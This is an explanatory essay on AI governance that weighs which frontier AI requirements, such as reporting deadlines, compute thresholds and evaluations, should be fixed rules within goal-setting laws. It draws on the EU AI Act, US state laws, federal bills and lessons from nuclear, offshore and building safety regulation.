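# Which frontier AI requirements should be fixed rules within a goal-setting regime

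## General duties, fixed rules and the laws that combine them

Goal-setting regulation specifies the result a firm must achieve and lets the firm choose the method, which it must then justify. It centres on a general duty, a broad obligation such as keeping risk at an acceptable level. Prescriptive regulation uses fixed rules, whose content the lawmaker settles in advance, so an inspector can check compliance without judging whether the firm's conduct was adequate. Governments have long used both forms in fields such as road traffic, finance and nuclear power. The laws that Europe and the United States have passed so far for the most capable AI models also mix the two.

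A motorway speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a fixed rule. Drivers know in advance what it forbids, and a camera can detect a breach. An instruction to "drive at a reasonable speed" is a general duty with the same purpose. It covers fog, ice and heavy traffic, which a single number cannot, but drivers have to work out what is reasonable, and a police officer or a court has to decide afterwards whether they got it right. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) takes this distinction from older writing on regulation and applies it to AI, using the terms rule-based and principle-based regulation. Other scholars write of performance-based, outcome-based or management-based regulation, and they disagree about whether these labels all mean the same thing.

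British road law combines a general duty to drive carefully with fixed speed limits. A driver doing 65 mph in thick fog where the limit is 70 has obeyed the limit but may still be guilty of careless driving. The limit is a floor, meaning a fixed rule that sets a minimum (here, of caution) and leaves the general duty in force above it. If the law instead accepted any speed under 70 as proof of reasonable driving, the driver would have a complete defence.

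### Specificity is a matter of degree

A requirement can be worded in many ways between a bare duty and a detailed rule. Schuett and colleagues give several examples for AI. The most abstract is that frontier AI systems "should be safe and secure". A narrower one requires the developer to evaluate a system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, and a still narrower one requires it to run that evaluation under a named protocol. The developer can decide whether to test at all under the first wording, but has almost no discretion under the last.

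As Schuett and colleagues argue, calling a whole regime rule-based or principle-based oversimplifies it, because the right degree of specificity differs from one requirement to the next. A law can set the exact hour a report is due without specifying how a developer should secure its model. The right degree can also change over time. Regulators may make a vague requirement more specific as good practice emerges, or loosen a detailed one, as American nuclear regulators did from the 1990s.

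The legislature does not have to write every specific rule itself. Schuett and colleagues distinguish legislation, regulations that an agency writes under it, and voluntary standards, and observe that higher-ranking texts are usually more abstract. New York's new AI law, for example, requires large developers to submit recurring summaries of certain risk assessments, while guidance from the state's Department of Financial Services sets the quarterly dates, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. An agency can change a date in guidance far more easily than a legislature can amend a statute.

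### Frontier models, training compute and evaluations

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models available. Because a general-purpose model can write code, translate, answer medical questions and do much else, nobody can list all its uses or misuses in advance. The models that meet this definition change as the technology improves. In 2024 Schuett and colleagues put GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra at the frontier, and the companies behind all three have since replaced them. A statute needs a more stable definition. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* describes New York's, which defines a foundation model as one with broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks, and a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. This definition still covers a model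 after better ones have overtaken it, but it never covers a very capable model that took less computation to train.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication). Laws write these totals as powers of ten; 10²⁶ is a one followed by 26 zeros, and ten times 10²⁵. New York counts the original training and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Lawmakers like compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas a model's abilities can emerge unpredictably during training, though some researchers dispute how common this is. Lawmakers use compute as a proxy for harm, but the link is indirect, because compute stands in for capability and capability for risk. Schuett and colleagues therefore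 treat a compute threshold as a first filter to identify the developers who must then assess their models' risks in detail.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially whether it could cause or enable serious harm. An evaluator might ask the model virology questions, give it software tools and a simulated network to break into, or compare how well people carry out a hazardous task with and without its help. The result depends on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. A model that fails a test after an afternoon of prompting may pass after a month of effort, so failing is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than passing is that it has one. Evaluations also require a model to test, so they are a poor way to decide who must notify a regulator before training starts.

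### What each form costs

A general duty adapts to new models without amendment, because the developer has to work out what it requires for each one. It makes the developer, who is most likely to know a safe method, responsible for finding one, and it rewards a developer that invents a better method. Checking compliance is expensive, because the regulator has to examine each developer's conduct on its facts. Two developers may also get different answers from the same words. A developer willing to take large risks may interpret the duty in its own favour, and when something goes wrong it can be unclear whether the developer is at fault for its interpretation or the regulator for accepting it.

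With a fixed rule, the regulator works out what firms must do once, at the start. After that, enforcement is easy and everyone knows what the rule requires. But the lawmaker has to know what good conduct looks like before writing the rule, and the rule then covers some cases that need no regulation and misses others that do. In a fast-moving field it also goes out of date. A rule is misspecified when its proxy no longer tracks its purpose, even if firms obey it faithfully. Firms may also comply without thinking about the rule's purpose, or deliberately game it. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and lowered emissions while the test was running.

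For frontier AI, they recommend starting with high-level principles, having regulators and third parties closely watch how developers comply, and urgently building up regulators' own expertise. They expect the regime to become more rule-based over time and allow that some requirements could be rules now. Their recommendation assumes, among other things, that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are still immature, that developers are best placed to improve those practices, and that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. They concede that anyone who rejects these assumptions may have reason to prefer more rules.

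The list also assumes that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information, and that they are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules. The second assumption may well be true, but it is in tension with the first because judging adequacy also takes expertise and information. The paper's answer is close oversight and new capacity, but capacity takes years to build. Until a regulator has it, the regulator can most confidently enforce requirements that need no judgement, such as filing a report on time or keeping a record. That is a reason to look for fixed rules even in a regime that rests mainly on a general duty.

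### The instruments as of December 2026

Among the binding laws, the European Union's AI Act, passed in May 2024, comes closest to a duty about results. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk", which the Act identifies chiefly by training compute. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act does not specify how much mitigation is enough. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, gives some guidance on this. The Code is voluntary, and providers can show compliance by following it or by other means. Under the Act's timetable, the duties took effect in August 2025 and the Commission can enforce them from August 2026.

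The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2 December), so its binding AI rules come from the states. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Illinois has enacted a comparable law, SB 315, which will also require developers to undergo outside audits of their safety compliance from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026. According to Mondaq, the final version adopted California's compute and revenue thresholds.

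The RAISE Act's requirements fall into two tiers, according to National Law Review. Any frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it deploys a new model and must report critical safety incidents. Only large developers must also maintain a public safety framework, register with the state and submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The Paypers instead describes the Act as a law for large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but the two-tier reading is more reliable because it goes requirement by requirement. On that reading, the Act's fixed reporting rules cover more developers than its more open-ended duty to manage risk. A new office within the Department of Financial Services will administer the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

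Several federal proposals would add to these laws or partly displace them. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would cover developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations, with requirements that grow with the developer's size. Obernolte lists model cards (short public descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments among them. The July text released by Trahan (2026) defines an assessment as a review by a licensed outside body of the "adequacy" of a very large developer's framework, governance and safeguards. According to the summary Trahan published with it, the test is whether these achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". This is in substance a general duty, though an assessor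 rather than an inspector would judge compliance. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

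Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers to test models for serious risks, publish safety plans and submit to regular review by registered outside evaluators. Only the Department of Commerce could seek to block a model, and only by persuading a federal judge that the model met a fixed threshold of foreseeable harm. The bill takes its scope from a framework Anthropic published in June 2026, which would cover only developers that train very large models and also exceed a set level of AI revenue or research spending.

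The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would instead fix the procedure for releasing a model. MeriTalk reports that developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access before release and could generally deploy only after carrying out its recommendations. The procedure includes a deadline for the NSA, and the developer may deploy if the agency misses it. An executive order of 2 June 2026 already provides for voluntary early government access and expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

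| Instrument | Status, December 2026 | General duty | Kinds of fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force; duties apply | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Compute threshold; mandatory evaluation and incident reporting |
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025; voluntary | Gives content to the Act's duties | Reporting timetables; record-keeping periods |
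| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Maintain and publish a safety framework | Compute and revenue thresholds; incident deadline; whistleblower protections |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; in force from 1 January 2027 | Maintain, apply and publish a safety framework (large developers) | Compute and revenue thresholds; incident deadlines; registration; yearly review |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; in force from the start of 2027 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's, plus independent audits |
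| FRONTIER Act | House bill, in committee; under revision | Achieve acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk, as an outside assessor judges it | Compute threshold; size tiers; incident reports |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft, not introduced | Test for serious risks and publish safety plans | Size thresholds; evaluators' reporting deadline; harm threshold for a court order |
| American AI Security Act | House bill, in committee | Carry out the NSA's recommendations before release | Access before release; time limit on review |

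Some entries under "general duty" demand more than others. The state laws require a developer to have a framework and publish it, and in New York the framework must address a list of subjects that includes risk assessment, mitigation, deployment decisions and the security of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). The developer still chooses how much risk to accept, and a regulator can confirm that the framework exists and covers the listed subjects without judging its quality. Much of what looks like goal-setting in these laws is therefore closer to a fixed rule about paperwork. The EU's duty to mitigate and the FRONTIER Act's test of acceptability go further, but someone then has to decide what "acceptable" means.

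How the federal and state rules would fit together is unsettled. The main federal attempts to override state AI laws over the past year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The outline that Trahan released on 19 November replaces this with "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A floor in a goal-setting regime relates a rule to a duty rather than one government's law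 to another's, but the logic is the same, and both kinds of floor work best with numbers. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident is clearly stricter than California's 15 days. Only a court or an agency could decide whether a state's duty to "mitigate" is more protective than a federal duty to reach an "acceptable" level, probably one developer at a time.

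## How fixed rules work in nuclear, offshore and building safety

Anyone who wants to run a nuclear reactor in Great Britain needs a site licence, which normally comes with the same 36 conditions. *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), published by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes most of them as "non-prescriptive and goal-setting". The law requires ONR, which regulates the sites, to attach whatever conditions it considers necessary or desirable for safety, and ONR can vary or revoke any of them at any time. The few requirements that the conditions do fix are therefore ones that an experienced regulator thought worth fixing.

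### The licence conditions

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), a guide for inspectors, reprints all 36 conditions. Condition 10, on training, is typical. It requires the licensee to "make and implement adequate arrangements for suitable training" of everyone whose work may affect safety. ONR may require the licensee to submit any part of those arrangements for approval, and the licensee cannot change an approved part without further approval. About twenty of the conditions call for "adequate arrangements", on subjects from emergencies and maintenance to radioactive waste and dismantling the plant. Several others use equally open words. Condition 27, for example, forbids a licensee to operate a plant without "suitable and sufficient" safety mechanisms.

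Even the condition on incidents (condition 7) sets no deadline. It requires the licensee to have adequate arrangements for notifying, recording, investigating and reporting incidents, and ONR may specify which incidents these must cover. Any time limit has to come from somewhere else, such as the approved arrangements. New York's 72-hour rule for AI developers is more prescriptive.

A minority of the conditions do fix something:

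| Condition | What it fixes | Room to vary |
|---|---|---|
| 3, property | No transfer of the site's freehold or lease without ONR's consent | ONR decides each case |
| 5, nuclear material sent off site | The contents of the record; 30 years' retention, or 50 if someone steals or loses the material | ONR may approve a period other than 30 years |
| 6, documents | 30 years' retention for every record and certificate under the licence | ONR may approve other periods |
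| 13, nuclear safety committee | At least seven members; five at each meeting, one of them independent; minutes to ONR within 14 days | A separate procedure for urgent advice, which ONR approves |
| 31, shutdown | Shutdown when ONR directs it; no restart without consent | ONR sets the time allowed |

The committee rule combines fixed numbers with a goal. The numbers ensure that a meeting takes place, that at least one outsider attends and that ONR receives the minutes. They cannot guarantee good advice, so the condition also requires that the members' combined experience should enable them to advise the licensee authoritatively. The licensee may reject the committee's advice, but must then tell ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons.

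Licensees also write fixed rules for themselves. Condition 23 requires a licensee to produce a safety case, a documented argument that an operation is safe, and work out from it the limits within which the plant must run. The licensee must keep within these limits, called operating rules, at all times. If ONR approves a rule, the licensee cannot change it alone, but ONR can agree to suspend it temporarily. The safety frameworks that American state laws now require of large AI developers resemble operating rules in that the developer sets the limits, but the developer can change them without a regulator's approval.

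### Consent, approval and direction

ONR enforces the open conditions mainly through written powers. A consent is permission to take a step that the licensee may not take without it. An approval freezes a document or procedure in its current form. A direction orders the licensee to do something, such as review its safety case, halt construction or shut down a plant. A plant that has shut down on ONR's direction "shall not be started up again thereafter without the consent of ONR". ONR can modify or withdraw any of these decisions.

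Many of the powers take effect only when ONR chooses to use them. Conditions 19 to 22, which cover building, altering and commissioning a plant, require the licensee to divide the work into stages where appropriate. The licensee needs consent to move from one stage to the next only if ONR "so specifies". ONR's 2026 guidance lists the usual hold points for a new installation: the first structural concrete for a building that matters to nuclear safety, commissioning (which includes bringing fuel onto the site), and the start of operation, which for a reactor means the first self-sustaining chain reaction. At each hold point, the licensee submits its safety case and waits for ONR's decision.

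A hold point fixes when a decision is made and who makes it, but ONR's specialists still have to judge from the safety case what counts as safe enough. The licensee knows in advance that it must stop, and an inspector can easily tell whether it did. But the protection depends on how well ONR assesses what the licensee submits.

### Radiation dose limits

Radiation dose limits apply to the outcome itself. *The Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017* require every employer to limit doses to staff and the public. Schedule 3 sets the annual limits at 20 millisieverts (mSv) for an adult employee, 6 for a trainee under 18 and, with an exception for people near medical patients, 1 for anyone else. The millisievert is a unit of dose to the body, weighted for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches. People in the UK receive about 3 mSv a year on average from background sources, according to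 the consultancy Ionactive's *IRR17 (12)*.

These dose limits are less arbitrary than a speed limit because they can be tied to an estimate of risk. Radiation protection bodies commonly assume that risk rises in proportion to dose, with about 5% extra lifetime risk of fatal cancer for each sievert (1,000 mSv). On that assumption, a year at 20 mSv adds a risk of 0.02 × 5% = 0.1%, or one in 1,000, and a year at 1 mSv adds one in 20,000. Legislators could therefore decide roughly how much risk one person may bear and convert it into a dose that a worker's badge can measure.

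The general duty still applies below the limit. British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which people in the industry also call ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The employer weighs the cost of a further precaution against the risk it would remove. *Dose monitoring, assessment and recording*, guidance from Britain's general workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, treats reducing all exposure as the fundamental requirement and adds that the result should be below the limits. If a worker receives 12 mSv a year and a cheap shield would cut that to 4, the employer has broken the duty despite keeping within the limit. If the worker receives 21 mSv, the employer has broken the limit and cannot justify it by the cost of shielding.

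Under the duty alone, weighing cost against risk can justify a high dose for a few people whose protection would be very expensive. The dose limit prevents this. But if the limit were the only rule, employers would have no reason to reduce doses below 20 mSv a year. Ionactive puts the average dose for most radiation workers at under 1 mSv a year. The duty probably explains part of that gap, though many of these jobs would involve little radiation under any rule.

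The Regulations allow one exception to the main limit, subject to further fixed rules. If an employer can show that 20 mSv is impracticable for a particular employee's work, the regulator may authorise a limit of 100 mSv over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year. The employer must first consult the affected staff and give 28 days' notice. It must investigate and report any suspected dose above 20 mSv in a year, review the arrangement at least every five years, and keep a record of its reasons for 30 years or until the date when the worker would turn 75, whichever is later. The regulator can order a return to the ordinary limit.

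A limit with a scientific basis can still be wrong. The annual dose limit for the lens of the eye fell from 150 to 20 mSv when the 2017 Regulations came into force (Health and Safety Executive, 2018). Until then, an employer could expose a worker's eyes to 7.5 times the dose now allowed without breaching the limit, and only the general duty required the employer to keep the dose lower.

### Piper Alpha

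Offshore oil regulation reached a similar mixture from the opposite direction. On 6 July 1988 explosions and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a platform in the British North Sea, and killed 167 men. The permit-to-work system had failed, so the night shift tried to restart a pump without knowing that a safety valve had been removed from it for maintenance. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations in November 1990, and the government accepted all of them.

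Cullen objected that many of the existing safety regulations imposed solutions rather than objectives, as Vielvoye (1990) reported in the trade press. Technology had overtaken some of them. He also feared that compliance would take precedence over wider safety considerations and that the rules would discourage sound innovation. He wanted operators to write safety cases, audit their own safety management and satisfy a new regulator that both were adequate. New installations would not start work until the regulator had accepted the safety case.

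Cullen did not want to abolish prescription. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, told the Commons that the new regulations should mainly set goals but that some detailed ones would still be necessary (Hansard, 1990). Vielvoye lists some of the specific measures Cullen recommended. Lifeboats should have room for 150% of the people on board, and life rafts for all of them. Everyone should have a survival suit and a smokehood that lasts at least ten minutes. Standby vessels should carry two fast rescue craft.

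All of these concern escape, and their value hardly depends on how an accident starts or how the platform is designed. Cullen left more to the operator where the engineering was unsettled. The industry had at one stage expected him to require isolation valves on most undersea pipelines, but he instead recommended research into making the valves cheaper and more reliable. In the meantime, operators would have to show that they had guarded adequately against pipeline hazards.

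The lifeboat figure could not be enough by itself. On Piper Alpha the fire made escape by lifeboat impossible, and most of the 61 survivors climbed down ropes and hoses or jumped. Cullen therefore also recommended several different routes to the sea, and a protected refuge where the crew could shelter while someone assessed the emergency.

Poor inspection was also at fault, along with the old rules. Government inspectors visited the platform in June 1987 and June 1988 and missed what Cullen called "clear cut and readily ascertainable deficiencies". He partly blamed persistent understaffing and poor guidance. Frank Dobson, for the opposition, said there were eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations. Wakeham replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980, presumably on a wider count. An inspectorate that overlooks an obvious defect will not do better with a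 safety case, which is harder to check.

The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) dates the main reform to November 1992, with effect from 31 May 1993. By March 1996 the government had made four new sets of regulations and revoked much of the old law, and nobody could lawfully operate an installation without an accepted safety case (Hansard, 1996). The safety case requirement is a fixed rule, and the goal-setting parts of the regime depend on it.

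In *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered by free market philosophy*, Charles Woolfson, a critic of the industry, accuses operators of exploiting the change by dismissing any regulation with specific targets as old-fashioned and "prescriptive", and by using the language of modern goal-setting to keep wide discretion for themselves. His charge is about lobbying and does not refute Cullen's case for goals, but it does explain why someone other than the firms bound by the fixed rules has to write the list.

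### Leaky buildings and combustible cladding

New Zealand moved further towards goal-setting. The Building Act 1991 and the code that followed replaced detailed local bylaws with performance requirements, such as that walls must keep out water that could cause damage. Builders could follow an officially accepted method or propose their own, and private certifiers competed with local councils to approve the work. During the 1990s, many houses were built with flush, plaster-style cladding, little or no drainage gap behind it, and untreated pine framing. Water got in and could not get out, and the timber rotted. A 2009 estimate for the government put the number of affected homes at about 42,000 and the cost at NZ$11.3 billion.

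In *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003), the political scientist Peter May traced much of the failure to weak accountability. Designers, builders, product makers, certifiers and councils each handled part of the work, but the regime held none of them firmly responsible for the result. The code set a precise requirement that structural framing last at least 50 years, but an inspector cannot check this on the day a house is finished. The requirement therefore lacked the easy enforcement that people expect from a fixed rule.

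The government later required accreditation for the bodies that approve building work. It also revised the official method to bring back treated timber and call for drained cavities behind cladding on riskier designs. Builders could still propose something else, but they now had a reliable method to follow, and the bodies approving their work were stricter.

England's Building Regulations also set a goal for fire safety, requiring external walls to resist the spread of flame adequately, given the building's height and use. In June 2017 a fire climbed the outside of Grenfell Tower in London and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had added panels with a polyethylene core. The public inquiry concluded in 2019 that the walls had not met the requirement, so the general duty already covered the danger, but everyone who approved or fitted the panels had misjudged whether they met it.

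Dame Judith Hackitt's review of building safety, which the government commissioned after the Grenfell Tower fire, favoured an outcomes-based system. It did not recommend a ban on combustible cladding, but ministers imposed one. Since December 2018, the outer walls of new blocks of flats and certain other residential buildings with a floor at least 18 metres up may contain only materials in the two best European fire classes, apart from a list of exempt components. An architect can check a proposed panel against its certificate without judging how a fire might spread.

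The ban also had drawbacks. A block whose top floor is at 17.5 metres falls outside it and is covered only by the general requirement. The ban kept structural timber out of the external walls of tall blocks, which annoyed architects who wanted low-carbon buildings. In 2019 the High Court ruled that it could not apply to blinds and shutters because the government had not consulted properly. In 2022 ministers extended the ban to hotels and outlawed the most dangerous composite panels at any height.

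### American reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began with detailed rules and has been loosening some of them, including its fire rules, for more than thirty years. In 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire that burned through the cables of safety systems meant to back each other up. In 1980 the NRC prescribed how to protect such cables. One option was a barrier that could withstand three hours of fire, and another was 20 feet of separation with nothing combustible in between, plus detectors and automatic suppression. Many older plants could not meet these requirements, and the NRC granted hundreds of exemptions. Since 2004 plants have been able to choose a performance-based standard instead and analyse the fire risk of each area.

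Detailed rules had also led designers and regulators to concentrate on the sudden rupture of the largest cooling pipe. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 instead started with minor faults, when a valve stuck open and operators misread the loss of water. Probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the likelihood of each chain of failures that could damage the reactor core, had already suggested that small leaks deserved more attention. In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using the method more widely.

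Under 1998 guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a plant that wants to change the terms of its licence estimates how much the change would raise the yearly chance of core damage. The NRC regards an increase below one in a million as very small. It will consider an increase of up to one in 100,000 if the plant's total yearly chance stays under about one in 10,000, and it will not normally consider a larger increase. The plant must also keep its layers of backup and its safety margins, so a favourable estimate is never enough by itself. The NRC calls this approach "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based".

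Some fixed values stayed the same through these changes. The NRC originally prescribed a deliberately pessimistic method for calculating how well a reactor's emergency cooling would work. In 1988 it let plants use realistic models instead, provided that they accounted for the uncertainty. It still required the calculation to show that the metal tubes around the fuel would not exceed 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Engineers could model cooling better by then, but the tubes still started to fail at the same temperature.

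### What the surviving rules have in common

Most of the rules that lasted specify who must be told, which records must exist, when work must stop and how much harm one person may suffer, rather than how to engineer the plant. The American cable rules specified plant layout, which varies between designs, and the NRC had to waive them repeatedly. By contrast, a new type of reactor does not make the 14-day limit for sending minutes to ONR obsolete.

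These fixed rules also depend on facts that exist at the time of inspection. An inspector can count lifeboat seats or read a dosimeter, but the durability of a New Zealand house frame would not be known for decades.

Many of these fixed rules allow exceptions with the regulator's approval. ONR can approve a different retention period, and the radiation regulator can authorise the five-year dose limit for an individual. Because the regulator can deal with awkward cases this way, they are not a reason to scrap the rule. Governments can also revise the rule itself, as with the eye dose limit, and a later section explains how.

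The cladding ban is the exception because it directly restricts design. It was justified because safer materials were already on sale and, by 2018, nobody seriously disputed the danger of these panels on tall buildings, though it took a disaster to establish that. Such a rule can be worth having, but it takes more work to maintain than a filing deadline, as four years of litigation and amendment showed.

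### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Scientists had studied the effects of radiation on the body for decades before most of these rules existed, and they have followed the survivors of the atomic bombings since 1950. That research allows legislators to turn a tolerable risk into a dose limit. No comparable evidence links the FLOP used to train an AI model to the chance that it helps someone cause a catastrophe. Unlike a dose limit, a compute threshold can therefore only identify models that deserve a closer look.

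The early nuclear regulators also knew more than the firms they regulated, so they could write detailed rules. The US Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, ran the government's own reactor programme before it licensed private plants, and Britain's first power reactors came out of the state's atomic energy authority. In frontier AI, as Schuett and colleagues assume, developers have most of the knowledge. That weakens the case for having the regulator specify the engineering, as the early American one did, but it matters much less for a record-keeping rule.

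Hold points are harder to apply to AI than to nuclear plants. Pouring the first concrete and loading the first fuel are visible events that happen once in a plant's life, at a known site. An AI developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and may continue training it afterwards. A law could require a government check at public release, but by then the model may already have been writing the developer's code, with access to the company's internal systems.

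The comparison favours goals for AI on one point. The New Zealand code expected small builders and local councils to judge novel designs, and many of them could not. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, which is plausible for companies with billions in revenue and their own safety researchers. It is harder to say who would check their judgement. ONR can leave so much to "adequate arrangements" because it has inspectors who can tell a licensee that its arrangements are inadequate and, if necessary, shut the plant.

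## Tests for deciding whether to fix a requirement

Nuclear and offshore regulators worked out which requirements to fix over several decades, often after an accident. Lawmakers regulating frontier AI have to choose much sooner. They can draw on a list of questions that Schuett and colleagues wrote for AI, an older economic comparison of rules and general duties, and a study of how rules for new technologies have failed.

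### How specific, and who decides

Schuett and colleagues split the decision into how specific a requirement can be and who should supply the detail. They pose four questions for each part.

The most detail a rule should have depends partly on how well people understand the risk. Before writing a detailed rule, a lawmaker should know how the harm comes about and be able to predict how the risk will change, and experts should broadly agree. The lawmaker also has to know what behaviour would reduce the risk, which is easier when best practice exists and varies little between firms. Radiation dose limits do well on both tests, because the harm is well studied and shielding reduces it.

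The other two questions about the maximum concern legal certainty and incentives. A fixed rule usually gives firms more certainty, which matters more where they need to plan long-term investments. But a long list of technical rules can cost more to follow than a plain principle. A firm whose interests match the public's will probably interpret an open duty sensibly. Where those interests diverge, Schuett and colleagues say lawmakers should either prescribe the behaviour or closely oversee how the firm interprets its duty.

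The questions about who should supply the detail divide the work among the legislature, the regulator and standards bodies:

- Who has the expertise and information, now and in the near future?
- How often will the requirement need updating, and how hard is that for each body? Legislatures are usually slowest, but standards bodies that need consensus among many members can also be slow.
- Whose incentives match the purpose of the regulation? Industry may dominate a standards body and care mainly about compliance costs. A regulator may care only about avoiding accidents and ignore the cost to innovation.
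- Can the body that delegates the work oversee it or take it back? A regulator can, for example, keep the power to decide whether following a voluntary standard counts as compliance.

### Results for nine safety practices

Schuett and colleagues apply the questions to nine practices from a paper that Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published before the 2023 AI Safety Summit.

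| Practice | Recommended wording | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Capability scaling policies (a developer's plan for adding safeguards as its models become more capable) | Abstract | Experts disagree about which safeguards suit which capabilities |
| Model evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | Abstract, even in voluntary standards | No established best practice; developers know best how to test their own models |
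| Reporting on models, safety measures and incidents | Quite specific | Governments know roughly what to ask for; developers have reasons to withhold it |
| Security controls | In between | Details vary between systems, but national security experts know a lot about attackers |
| Channels for outsiders to report vulnerabilities | Specific for ordinary software flaws, looser for flaws in the model | Software firms have run such programmes for years; developers often do not know how to patch a model |
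| Marking AI-generated content | Rather specific | Other fields have standards that developers could adapt |
| Research on AI risks | Abstract | Little agreement on priorities |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | The best techniques will change |
| Controls on training data | Quite abstract for now | The risks that a dataset can create are poorly understood |

Reporting is the clearest candidate for a fixed rule. Developers already publish model cards, but they have a reason to disclose less than the public needs because they want to protect their intellectual property. Schuett and colleagues think regulators can write these requirements themselves, because regulators routinely collect information and are less likely than standards bodies to be influenced by industry.

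Evaluation methods, by contrast, are better left to developers, because the best way to elicit a model's abilities can differ significantly between models and each developer's own staff know most about theirs. Under the paper's approach, a law could still name the kinds of capability that developers must test, require independent third parties to take part, and require that the results inform decisions about release. Nuclear hold points divide the work between regulator and operator in much the same way.

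Two other practices also have some parts that are ready to become fixed rules and others that are not. A law that set safety research priorities would be premature because nobody agrees on which research matters most, but there is more agreement on first steps such as giving outside researchers access to models. Similarly, a developer can promise not to sue people who report flaws in its model, even if it does not know how to fix those flaws.

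The rating for marking AI-generated content looks too generous. Standards exist for recording a file's origin, but Schuett and colleagues observe that people can tamper with current watermarks. They ask whether the required behaviour would reduce the risk, and a detailed watermarking rule would be hard to justify on that test. They do want new standards, such as any for content made by AI agents, to remain fairly abstract.

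They call the framework "a rather coarse tool" and admit they are substantially uncertain about where each practice belongs. The government list was already fairly specific, so the exercise could not recommend a law that omits these practices altogether. The ratings also date from 2024, and best practice may have emerged since in areas where they found none.

### What changes if an assumption fails

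Schuett and colleagues prefer principles, but their preference rests on seven assumptions. They suggest that if any of these fails, lawmakers might specify permitted training procedures, list capabilities that models must not have, or even cap training compute. Three conditions would favour such rules: adequate safety measures exist and lawmakers can specify them, people outside the developers can innovate on safety as well as developers can, and legal certainty is a key aim.

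Not all of the assumptions work this way, however. Lawmakers could write more detailed rules if the risks were well understood and safety practices were mature. They could also do so if developers could not cope with regulatory uncertainty, perhaps because the law also covered small firms without large legal departments.

Regulators with plenty of expertise could write better rules, but they could also supervise a general duty better, as the Office for Nuclear Regulation does, so greater expertise could favor either approach. If regulators were no better at judging a developer's practices than at writing detailed rules, a general duty would lose much of its appeal, but detailed rules would not become more appealing.

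If developers' incentives matched the public interest, the case for fixed rules would be weaker, because under the framework's reasoning such firms can have more latitude.

### Do developers' incentives call for more fixed rules now?

Schuett and colleagues believe that market incentives will probably lead developers to underinvest in safety. A developer bears only part of the losses from a disaster, and one that expects the winner of the AI race to take everything may accept more danger to win. This is an argument for fixing many more requirements now, at least until regulators have enough staff to challenge a developer's interpretation of its duty.

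They say it is unclear whether the mismatch of incentives favours rules or principles, because a developer that would bend a principle may game a rule instead.

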